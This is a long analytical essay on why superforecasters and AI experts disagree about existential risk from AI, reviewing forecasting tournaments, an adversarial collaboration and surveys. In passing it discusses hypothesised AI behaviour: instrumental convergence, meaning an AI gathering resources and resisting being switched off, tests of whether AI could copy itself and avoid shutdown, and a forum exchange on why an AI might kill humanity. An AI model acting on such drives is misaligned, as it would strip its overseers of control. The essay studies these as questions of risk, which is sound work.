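Two of the group's other answers, both about artificial general intelligence (AGI), allow a slightly closer comparison. The question defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the economy as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would. The members put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI came by 2070, at 38%. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least about 12% that AGI arrives by 2070 and an AI catastrophe follows. For the five members without close ties to effective altruism, the same calculation gives 6%. Multiplying group averages is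 crude, and the results include catastrophes that could come after 2100 or leave survivors. But 12% is more than 30 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 6% is about 16 times as high. Differences in wording probably explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that they explain most of it.

Individual estimates of takeover within the group also varied widely, from 3% to 91.5%. The 14% combines only three of the five forecasters' estimates, because the post's author dropped the highest and the lowest. The author then took the geometric mean of the odds for the other three, which means converting each probability to odds (25% is 1 to 3), taking the cube root of their product, and converting the result back to a probability.

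Recruitment is the most obvious explanation for the group's high estimates. The author says that the group added some strong forecasters through social connections, which made it lean more towards effective altruism than it otherwise would have. Most members had also read, or at least skimmed, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five members had some expertise in AI. The group therefore differed from the tournament's superforecasters in social ties, reading and technical background, and its members had also spent weeks hearing one another's opinions. Any of these could have raised their estimates.

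The author had expected "tons of skepticism" and was surprised that almost everyone gave at least a 5% chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070. This is some evidence that the founders had not knowingly gathered people who were already worried. But the lower figure for the five members without close ties suggests that the ties mattered. These five thought it slightly more likely than the whole group did that AI would transform the world by 2100 (86% against 81%), so their lower estimate of takeover did not come from doubts about progress. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it involves so few people, several of whom became more involved in effective altruism after joining.

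A good forecasting record and some reading on AI risk are evidently not enough to produce such high estimates, since the skeptics of 2023 had both and their median stayed near 0.1%. But neither group was a random sample. To test how the reading affects a typical superforecaster, researchers could recruit superforecasters with no ties to either camp and randomly assign half of them to read Carlsmith's report and discuss it for a few weeks.

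### Choosing participants by their forecasts

The institute chose the 2023 groups using cut-offs, below 1% for the skeptics and above 10% for the concerned group. This ensured a strong disagreement to study, which random selection could not have guaranteed. Karger himself says that the study "accentuated" the disagreement in the tournament. The group sizes also don't show how common either view is, because the institute decided to put eleven people in each.

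The skeptics were also more skeptical than most superforecasters. Their initial median for existential catastrophe was 0.10%, about a quarter of the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction, even though existential catastrophe is mostly the broader outcome. People who quote the 250-fold gap as the distance between forecasters and experts therefore overstate both the forecasters' skepticism and the experts' concern.

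The cut-offs excluded people with intermediate views. The median AI expert in the tournament put the risk of extinction at 3%, which was too high for the skeptics and, unless that expert's estimate for existential catastrophe was much higher, too low for the concerned group. The median member of the public, at 2%, would not have qualified as a skeptic either. This is a loss, because people with intermediate views may be the easiest to persuade, and seeing which way they moved would have tested the arguments more fairly than studying people who had already made up their minds. Firm convictions are probably more common at the extremes, and if so, the study understates how far debate moves people in general.

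Comparing extremes can also make other differences look more important than they are. In 2023, the institute asked about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. On a similar question in the tournament, with a deadline of 2100, the AI experts gave 25% and the superforecasters 2% to 3%. So the disagreement about growth existed before anyone selected people by their views on risk, but it was smaller. The same may be true of other beliefs that appear to divide the two groups.

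The institute also wanted skeptics whose good written reasoning and collaborative manner had stood out to its researchers or to other participants. This partly answers the complaint about weak participants, since these were some of the tournament's better ones. The effect on their willingness to change their minds is less clear. Collaborative people may listen more, but someone who has already written a careful defence of a low estimate has probably found replies to the common objections.

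The gap's persistence to the end of May is still informative, because the cut-offs guaranteed a gap only at the start of April. If either side's estimates had depended on a simple oversight, or on never having heard a decent argument from the other side, two months of discussion should have changed at least some people's estimates a lot. But this is evidence only about these 22 people, who were probably harder to persuade than most.

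### Regression to the mean

The small changes in the two groups' estimates may have had nothing to do with the debate. When researchers pick people for extreme answers, they pick some whose answers were extreme only that day. If someone's estimate of AI risk varies between 0.5% and 2% depending on what they have been reading, they qualify as a skeptic on a day when they say 0.8%. When asked again, they will probably give a higher number, even if nobody has persuaded them. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it should bring the estimates of two groups chosen from opposite extremes closer together.

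The timing makes regression to the mean a weak explanation here. The institute chose the skeptics by their answers in the 2022 tournament, so most of the regression should have shown up in their first forecasts for the new study, before the debate. This may have happened with at least one skeptic, who answered below 1% in the tournament but began the study at 3%. That rise could also reflect the new study's broader question or OpenAI's release of GPT-4, a much-discussed language model, between the two forecasts. The institute picked the concerned group for the forecasts it expected them to give, not for forecasts they had just given. Regression could still have played a part if those expectations came from things they had said when they were unusually alarmed.

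Regression also fits the direction of the changes in only one group. Every change in the concerned group was downward, as regression would predict. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it, and one gave no explanation. One participant, who cited the change in public attitudes, dropped from 60% to 30%. This lowered the group's mean by 2.7 percentage points, more than half of its total fall of 4.6.

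People don't always know why they changed their minds, and the debate may have made them pay more attention to the news. Still, if the news or regression caused some of the change in their forecasts, the participants persuaded each other even less than the medians suggest.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute has since begun a study that doesn't depend on opposing camps. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it says it wants to use monthly surveys to map the full range of views among experts and the public. The panel (LEAP) is to run for three years and, according to a summary of its launch, has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Surveys take much less of experts' time than a four-month debate, and Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute came to prefer surveys because so many experts left the tournament.

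"Expert" has a wider meaning in LEAP than in the tournament's AI figures. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers. This mixture is sensible for questions about AI's effects on society, but comparing LEAP's experts with its superforecasters does not repeat the 2022 comparison between AI specialists and superforecasters.

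LEAP repeats its surveys, so it can show whether experts and superforecasters come to expect similar progress in AI. Their forecasts of that progress were not very far apart in the 2022 tournament. Karger recalled in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected an advanced AI system in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060, under a definition that listed many capabilities.

Even if forecasters agreed completely about when AGI will arrive, they could still disagree about extinction. Someone can expect AGI by the middle of the century and think that people will keep it under control, or that it will have no reason to kill anyone. In the 2023 study, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. At the end of the study, the two groups' median forecasts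 of existential catastrophe by 2100 still differed by a factor of more than 150.

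## Hours spent and depth of engagement

Testing the effort explanation requires looking at how participants spent their time. Someone could spend 50 hours on a tournament but only two on AI, or all 50 on AI without hearing the other side's best arguments. Total hours are the easiest measure to collect, but the least useful for judging whether participants had a fair chance to change their minds.

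### Complaints about the 2022 tournament

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought that participants' efforts to persuade each other were spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

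A rough calculation supports him. The advertisement for experts asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks, so someone who did the minimum would have worked at most 48 hours. Split evenly, that is a little over three hours per question for 15 questions, or 49 minutes per question for 59. Several questions were about AI, and keen participants no doubt did more than the minimum, but others could have finished the tournament after spending no more than a day or two on AI.

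McCluskey's account also suggests why the time mattered. His main success was with someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that this person had other doubts they never got round to discussing. If someone's skepticism rests on ten such doubts, resolving one will hardly change their forecast, and each may take a long conversation. McCluskey also admitted, in a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, that he had been "unprepared to explain" why he thought people underrated AI, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. So participants may not have heard the best arguments even in the hours they did spend on AI.

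Damien Laird, another participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, noticed that his team seemed to become less engaged, posting fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. Superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams until the third of the four stages. If Laird's experience was typical, participation was falling when the two groups began working together, and the experts who dropped out would have left the superforecasters with even fewer people to argue with. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute designed the stages to encourage rationales that improved other people's forecasts. This gave participants a reason to argue well, but probably no more reason to do so about AI than about other topics.

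Scott Alexander also objected that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time. Most of these critics are more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, so they have a motive to believe that the other side never really listened. But one participant who disagreed with McCluskey about AI also thought that neither the tournament nor its online platform was designed to explore particular disagreements in depth. Some readers made the opposite complaint, that the experts had spent too much time talking to people who shared their views and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

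### What participants did in 2023

The 2023 collaboration dealt with the shortage of time by covering only AI. The institute asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour up to the weekly maximum. They worked between 25 and 100 hours. The skeptics' median was 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, while the concerned group's was 31, or just under four hours a week.

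The skeptics had more to do because the institute gave them extra reading and meetings with outside experts. Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics also generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts and written reasons. They met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, which the researchers take as a possible sign of greater conscientiousness. The concerned participants may also have needed less time because they already knew most of the material.

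The skeptics' reading included *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from the AI company DeepMind, the British government's research agency ARIA, and Open Philanthropy.

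The institute's staff moderated about 35 of the fortnightly calls between the groups, each lasting an hour, and a few more took place without a moderator. With eleven people on each side, that comes to three or four calls per person. Adding the forecasting questions, at the lengths the institute recommended, gives a rough timetable:

| Activity | Approximate hours per person |
|---|---|
| 33 quick forecasts, 10 minutes each | 5.5 |
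| 4 in-depth forecasts, an hour each | 4 |
| One-to-one calls with the other group | 3 to 4 |
| Sessions with outside experts (skeptics only) | 3 |

This leaves the median concerned participant about 18 of 31 hours, and the median skeptic about 64 of 80, for reading, writing and the online forum. Live conversation with the other side took up about a tenth of the concerned participant's time and less than a twentieth of the skeptic's. Most of the contact between the groups was therefore in writing.

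Some of the written discussion went well beyond a beginner's objections. In one thread, a skeptic under the alias Blake asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifetime. A moderator answered that the universe is expanding, so an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some with every year of delay, and that humans who had built one powerful AI might build a rival. Blake replied that a being intelligent enough to do all this would be unlikely to have such a narrow purpose. Another skeptic, Flint, suggested that an AI in a hurry for resources should simply leave Earth, since Earth has hardly any of them. But Flint's reply came 26 days after the moderator's post, and the moderator, who made the case for concern in this exchange, was a member of the institute's staff.

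The skeptics studied the case for concern about AI risk, but the concerned group had no equivalent preparation in the case against it. The study was therefore a better test of whether superforecasters had failed to absorb the arguments for AI risk than of whether AI experts had missed the arguments against it.

### Whether each side could explain the other's view

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers under headings, so readers can compare the arguments each side gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view. One of the arguments is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

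| Argument, as its own side gave it | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | |
| Many things would have to go wrong for extinction by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves limited weight without real examples | Yes |
| Little evidence shows that AIs would want to harm many people | Only in passing |
| Humans will probably solve alignment and control | Roughly |
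| 2100 is too soon | Only in passing |
| **Concerned group** | |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
| Base rates are a poor guide to such a new technology | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes |
| Alignment is hard and unsolved | Yes |
| Short-term incentives may make developers incautious | Yes |

Both sides did well, the skeptics slightly better. The one heading the skeptics missed was a minor theme even among the concerned group. They also added an argument of their own, that a very dangerous possibility warrants caution even if it is unlikely. This is some evidence against Alexander's suspicion that such people haven't really encountered the arguments, at least for these eleven skeptics after two months of study.

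But the test was not hard to pass. Participants had been reading these arguments for weeks, and they could have listed the main ones without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. The lists also combine each group's answers, so a few well-informed members could have supplied most of the matches while others understood little. In a stricter test, each participant would write the opposing case in full, and judges would try to distinguish it from cases written by people who hold that view. The institute could also have asked each group to grade the other's summaries of its views. During the project, it did not directly ask participants whether the other group understood their arguments.

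The study did ask participants how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or got facts wrong. These are decent results for people who disagreed by a factor of more than 100, but satisfaction is only loosely related to understanding, because someone can enjoy debating a polite opponent who misunderstands them.

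In their summary, Rosenberg and colleagues call the study "moderate evidence" against the idea that the disagreement comes from too little engagement, weak participants or misunderstanding. In their conclusion, they call it "strong evidence", without any new finding to justify the change. Both phrases come from the institute's original report, and *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed article on the study in December 2025. "Moderate" is the better description, because they concede that understanding an argument may involve more than being able to summarise it, and that this deeper understanding may take longer to reach.

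### How far the forecasts moved

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, so the gap shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by about 20%. But measuring the gap in percentage points makes even large relative changes in the skeptics' forecasts look small. A skeptic whose forecast rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, would have closed less than one point of the gap.

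Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are a fairer way to compare changes when probabilities are small. A 25% chance (1 to 3) gives −1.10 and a 0.10% chance (1 to 999) gives −6.91. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the person's starting point. Two people who agree on the strength of a piece of evidence should therefore move by the same amount in log-odds, even if one starts at 25% and the other at 0.1%.

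On this scale, the gap fell about 8%, from 5.81 to 5.34. The concerned group's median fell by 0.29, which lowered its odds by a quarter, and the skeptics' median rose by 0.18, which raised their odds by a fifth. Together, these changes reduced the ratio between the two groups' odds by a factor of 1.6, but full agreement would have required a factor of 333.

If the gap kept closing at the same rate in log-odds, closing it would take about twelve such projects, or nearly 1,000 hours for the median skeptic. Karger also used 1,000 hours when he asked whether more time would have produced agreement. The calculation is not a forecast, since there is no reason to expect people to keep changing their minds at a steady rate. It also overstates the debate's effect by attributing all the movement to it.

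The two groups' forecasts also did not overlap at the start or the end. The highest skeptic forecast was 3% at the start, and the lowest concerned forecast was 4%. At the end, they were 2% and 2.4%.

The group that spent fewer hours moved more on both scales. A simple version of the effort explanation predicts the opposite, but hours in the study are a poor measure of how much of the debate each person had heard. All the skeptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament. Many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety, and may have spent years on the subject while rarely meeting a well-prepared skeptic. If so, they could have encountered more new material in 31 hours than the skeptics did in 80.

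The skeptics' lack of movement is also less surprising than it looks. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then be higher than their present one. A rational skeptic should therefore expect their forecast to stay roughly the same. The effort explanation implies that this expectation is wrong and that proper exposure to the arguments would raise most skeptics' forecasts. The skeptics split nearly evenly between raising and lowering their forecasts, which gives that prediction little support.

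### What changed people's minds

The three concerned participants who cited policy responses to AI moved from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, a combined fall of 38 points. The group's forecasts fell by about 51 points in total, so these three account for roughly three-quarters of that. One of them made the same move as the group's median.

Not all of these changes were simply reactions to the news. The participant who went from 21% to 18% said the main reason was "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which had not really been part of their original model. This looks like an effect of effort, since the participant spent more time on the question and noticed a missing factor. The debate may also have helped draw attention to regulation, because the skeptics had been arguing that society would respond to dangerous AI. The shift was only three points, but it shows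 that "policy" and "debate" are not mutually exclusive explanations.

Participants were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. When the institute asked how particular policies would affect their forecasts, concerned participants often expected little change, but some later changed their forecasts a lot because of policy news. So they may also have been wrong afterwards about why their forecasts changed.

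### Missing comparisons

Rosenberg and colleagues had no control group. They could have recruited similar people to forecast at the start of April and the end of May without joining the debate. If those people had also become less worried, the news would be a likely explanation. If they had stayed at 25%, the debate would be a more plausible explanation. The lack of a control group matters more than usual because GPT-4 had just come out and public discussion of AI was changing quickly. News could also have hidden an effect of the debate. A skeptic might have found the arguments for concern more persuasive but the government response more reassuring, and ended up with the same forecast as before.

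Participants also chose their own hours. People who work 80 hours may differ from those who work 31 in conscientiousness, spare time or interest in the payment, and any of these could be related to how readily they change their minds. Comparing the two groups adds another problem, because they differed in starting views as well as hours. A proper test would randomly assign people with similar views to either 20 or 200 hours of study.

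The study included a small accidental test of how extra time affects answers. The institute asked two questions twice, first with a suggested limit of about ten minutes and later with about an hour. One was whether, by 2030, AI would have killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. In the ten-minute version, this was among the developments that would most have raised the concerned group's forecasts of existential catastrophe. In the longer version, the median participant would instead have lowered their forecast to 17%, perhaps because some people, given more time, realised that such disasters might frighten governments into acting. However, individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so a few people could have changed the median a great deal.

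The other question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to remove 5.7% of the disagreement based on the quick forecasts and 5.4% based on the careful ones, so the extra time made almost no difference. Effort can change what people think, sometimes a lot, but not reliably, and there is no sign that it brings the two sides together.

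Eight weeks may be too short. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether later studies would do better with a longer commitment, more background research and in-person meetings, or with a few people who work particularly well together and have research staff to help them. These suggestions are reasonable, because it is slow to find out why someone disagrees on a forum where a reply can take weeks.

Experience in other fields suggests keeping expectations low for how much adversarial collaboration changes beliefs. In a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave answers classified as "complicated". Some in the last group said that both theories had become more precise, or that they now knew when each applied. By this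 standard the 2023 participants were not unusually stubborn, since 15 of the 22 changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error. But forecasts can show changes that a scholar would not bother to mention, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Scholars in these projects can also run experiments together and confront each other with new results, whereas forecasters arguing about 2100 mostly end with the same evidence they started with.

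### Newcomers and people who had heard it before

The skeptics of 2023 had already spent months in a tournament about existential risk, so their small changes are weak evidence of how people respond when they first meet the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026) provide some evidence in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey at Harvard University of people who came to hear Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

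The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 who attended, 89 answered both before and after. Their median answer went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The effect depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

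| Prior familiarity | Number | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the experts comes from only two people, so it may mean nothing. The trend across the whole audience is clearer, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the change in estimate. Familiarity had no significant correlation with estimates before the event, so the trend isn't explained by experienced people starting too high to go any higher.

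If first exposure to the arguments has the largest effect, the first few hours matter far more than the next fifty. We would then expect only small changes from the skeptics in 2023, who had heard most of the arguments before, and we would learn little from those changes about whether a superforecaster new to the subject in 2022 had given it proper thought. Alexander's complaint about the tournament could still be partly right, but a much longer version of the 2023 study would be less likely to produce agreement.

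The study also found that, before the event, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk were no more worried, on average, than people who had heard a little. This is some evidence against the view that time spent on the arguments leads to concern, but the comparison only includes people who chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. Those who had studied the subject and dismissed it probably stayed at home, as did most people who had never thought about it.

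This audience was unusual in having a median of around 50% before anyone had spoken, and superforecasters who start below 1% might react quite differently. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report more worry after the talk, and that people's ratings of their own familiarity may not match what they know. They also had no comparison event with a skeptical speaker, so the newcomers may have responded to the strength of these particular arguments or may have been ready to follow whichever well-informed person they heard first.

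## Gaps in technical knowledge of AI

Forecasting skill is different from understanding how AI systems work (technical AI knowledge) and from being familiar with the arguments about their dangers (safety literacy). Even participants who worked long hours may have lacked technical knowledge or safety literacy.

A person can have technical knowledge of AI, safety literacy or forecasting skill without having the other two. Many machine learning researchers have technical knowledge but little safety literacy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 70% of the academics had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, although all of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms. A philosopher may know the arguments about extinction in detail but be unable to train even a simple model.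 A superforecaster may have an excellent record on elections and gold prices without having read anything about how AI works or why it might be dangerous.

People familiar with AI safety arguments aren't always worried about the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad reviewed Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, disputed several steps in its argument, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%.

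Some people doubt that a good forecaster needs subject knowledge. One commenter on the tournament pointed out that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts at geopolitics by combining expert opinions well, and that they had seen the same surveys of AI researchers as everyone else. Another replied that most people grow up with geopolitics in the news and so start with a passable understanding of it, but few people had such an understanding of AI. The reply seems right about where people start. The superforecasters' estimates were also far below the 5% typical of those surveys, so they must have had reasons for discounting the surveys, and critics doubt that those reasons were well informed.

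### Complaints from both sides

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

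McCluskey understood how they had reached this view. Someone who follows AI through the headlines would see 75 years of exaggeration, with real AI always predicted to be about 30 years away, and an industry rarely switches from overstating its progress to understating it. Skeptics also reminded him that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts had expected. He believed that the most general AI systems had gone from matching less than 1% of human cognition to around 10% in a decade, but he admitted that he had failed to back this impression with solid evidence, so a superforecaster could remain unconvinced without being ignorant about AI.

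Another participant, commenting on Scott Alexander's essay, broadly agreed with McCluskey but made the same complaint about the people worried about AI. In this participant's experience, most of them had only a superficial understanding of machine learning and hadn't engaged with substantial criticism from people such as Quintin Pope, a researcher who disputes the usual arguments for AI doom.

Both complaints could be accurate, because both sides of a tournament can be short of technical knowledge. But each participant saw only part of the tournament, and McCluskey says he was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The experts included some well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, whom he may never have met. The other participant also took part in the 2023 collaboration, so their impression may come partly from people they met there.

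### Did the superforecasters underestimate AI progress?

Superforecasters and experts hardly differed in their forecasts of how well AI would score on three standard tests in 2030. The tests were MATH, a set of competition math problems; Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a set of multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. If superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk because they did not know how fast AI was improving, they should also have expected much slower progress on these tests than the experts did.

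The groups agreed less about broader achievements. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. The superforecasters' median date for an AI passing a demanding Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, was 2060, and the experts' was 2045. McCluskey concluded that much of the disagreement was about what test scores mean. A high score might be a sign of growing general intelligence, or it might show only that developers had optimised a system for a narrow task, and two people who know the same scores can disagree about which is true. Agreement about the scores also doesn't show that either group knew much, since both could have been equally wrong.

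A survey after the tournament tested the explanation in another way, by asking participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. People usually report that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. However, 0.38% is the median for all 88 superforecasters, and only 78 of them answered the survey. Hadshar gives the tournament forecasts of those 78 separately, along with those of the AI experts who answered:

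| Outcome and assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AI is transformative by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AI is transformative by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

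"Transformative" meant that world output in some year exceeded the previous record by more than 15%.

To interpret the second row, suppose that AI can cause extinction this century only if AGI arrives by 2070. The chance of extinction is then the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the chance of extinction if it arrives. The superforecasters' figures imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 (0.225% divided by 1%), and the experts' figures imply 33%. These differ by a factor of only 1.5. The remaining factor of six in the gap between their extinction forecasts comes from their disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

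In the third row, however, where everyone assumes explosive growth, the ratio falls from nine to three, which is half the gap on a logarithmic scale. This fits McCluskey's guess that disagreement about how powerful AI would become this century accounted for about half of what still divided him from the skeptics. But only about 23 experts answered, and their median was twice as high when they assumed AGI as when they assumed explosive growth. That is odd, because such growth would suggest very capable AI. The medians may be unstable with so few people.

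The survey also asked for the chance of human extinction given AGI without saying that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%, so their answer, taken literally, means that AGI would add nothing to the danger. Most of them presumably took the question to be about extinction caused by AI, but the ambiguous wording makes it hard to draw precise conclusions from their answers.

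The results rule out the simplest version of the claim, that superforecasters were less worried than the experts only because they thought AGI would arrive late or never. When told to assume that it would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction risk was still a sixth of the experts'. But the assumption included no information about how such a system would behave, and someone who has never understood why advanced AI might be dangerous will not become much more worried on hearing that it will come soon.

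Some participants do seem to have misunderstood this. Hadshar lists the claim that AI systems won't have "ill intent" among the main arguments that teams gave against extinction. The usual worry is about misaligned goals, which don't require ill intent. Other arguments on the list don't involve this misunderstanding. One is that people will see the danger and keep AI away from critical systems. The list doesn't include how many forecasters relied on each argument, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from such mistakes.

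People may also have pictured different things when they imagined advanced AI. The survey defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, which wouldn't have to be far more intelligent than any human. In 2023, the skeptics and the concerned group agreed that AI would very probably surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. These are claims about what AI can do, so technical knowledge could still matter even though the groups agreed about cognitive work.

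### The survey of AI experts

Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people to find out whether AI experts who know less about safety are also less worried. About 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project.

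To measure safety literacy, Field asked people how well they knew four terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well":

- the AI alignment problem
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than humans
- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed

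Participants also rated four technical terms and said how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. The survey's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

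The least familiar experts tended to be the least concerned. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which is weak, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion. Each answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the true correlation could be moderate or almost zero.

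Other comparisons look stronger. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the rest. But part of this difference probably comes from the safety researchers, whom Field found mainly through the fellowship. The published shares for each occupation fit a total of 86 people better than 111, and eight of the 86 would be safety researchers. Their average agreement with the statement was 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few of them, if any, can have agreed. If all eight were among the roughly 25 people who knew the term well, and none of them agreed, then about four of the other 17 did, or 24%. That would still be below 41%, but the difference would be a third smaller and would depend on very few people.

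Knowing the terms is also a crude measure of understanding. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Many people had evidently reached the idea without knowing the term, perhaps from films or by thinking about it themselves.

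Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. For example, someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence may think a misbehaving AI would be easy to switch off, then change their mind after learning why it might try to prevent that. If unfamiliarity is the cause, teaching people these concepts should raise their concern.

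Concern could also lead researchers to study AI risk, since those who find AI alarming have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the field's vocabulary than colleagues who think the idea is silly. The survey would then show the same correlation even if reading had never made anyone more worried. Similar self-selection may have affected the tournament's experts.

Some other trait could also lead people both to read about AI safety and to find its conclusions convincing. People who enjoy philosophical arguments, for example, may be more likely to do both. Field contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which focuses on the limits of very advanced ones and uses thought experiments more readily. The 2023 skeptics had something like the engineering attitude. They generally gave theoretical arguments little weight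 but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more concerned. If such a trait explains the link, teaching skeptics the terms would not convince most of them.

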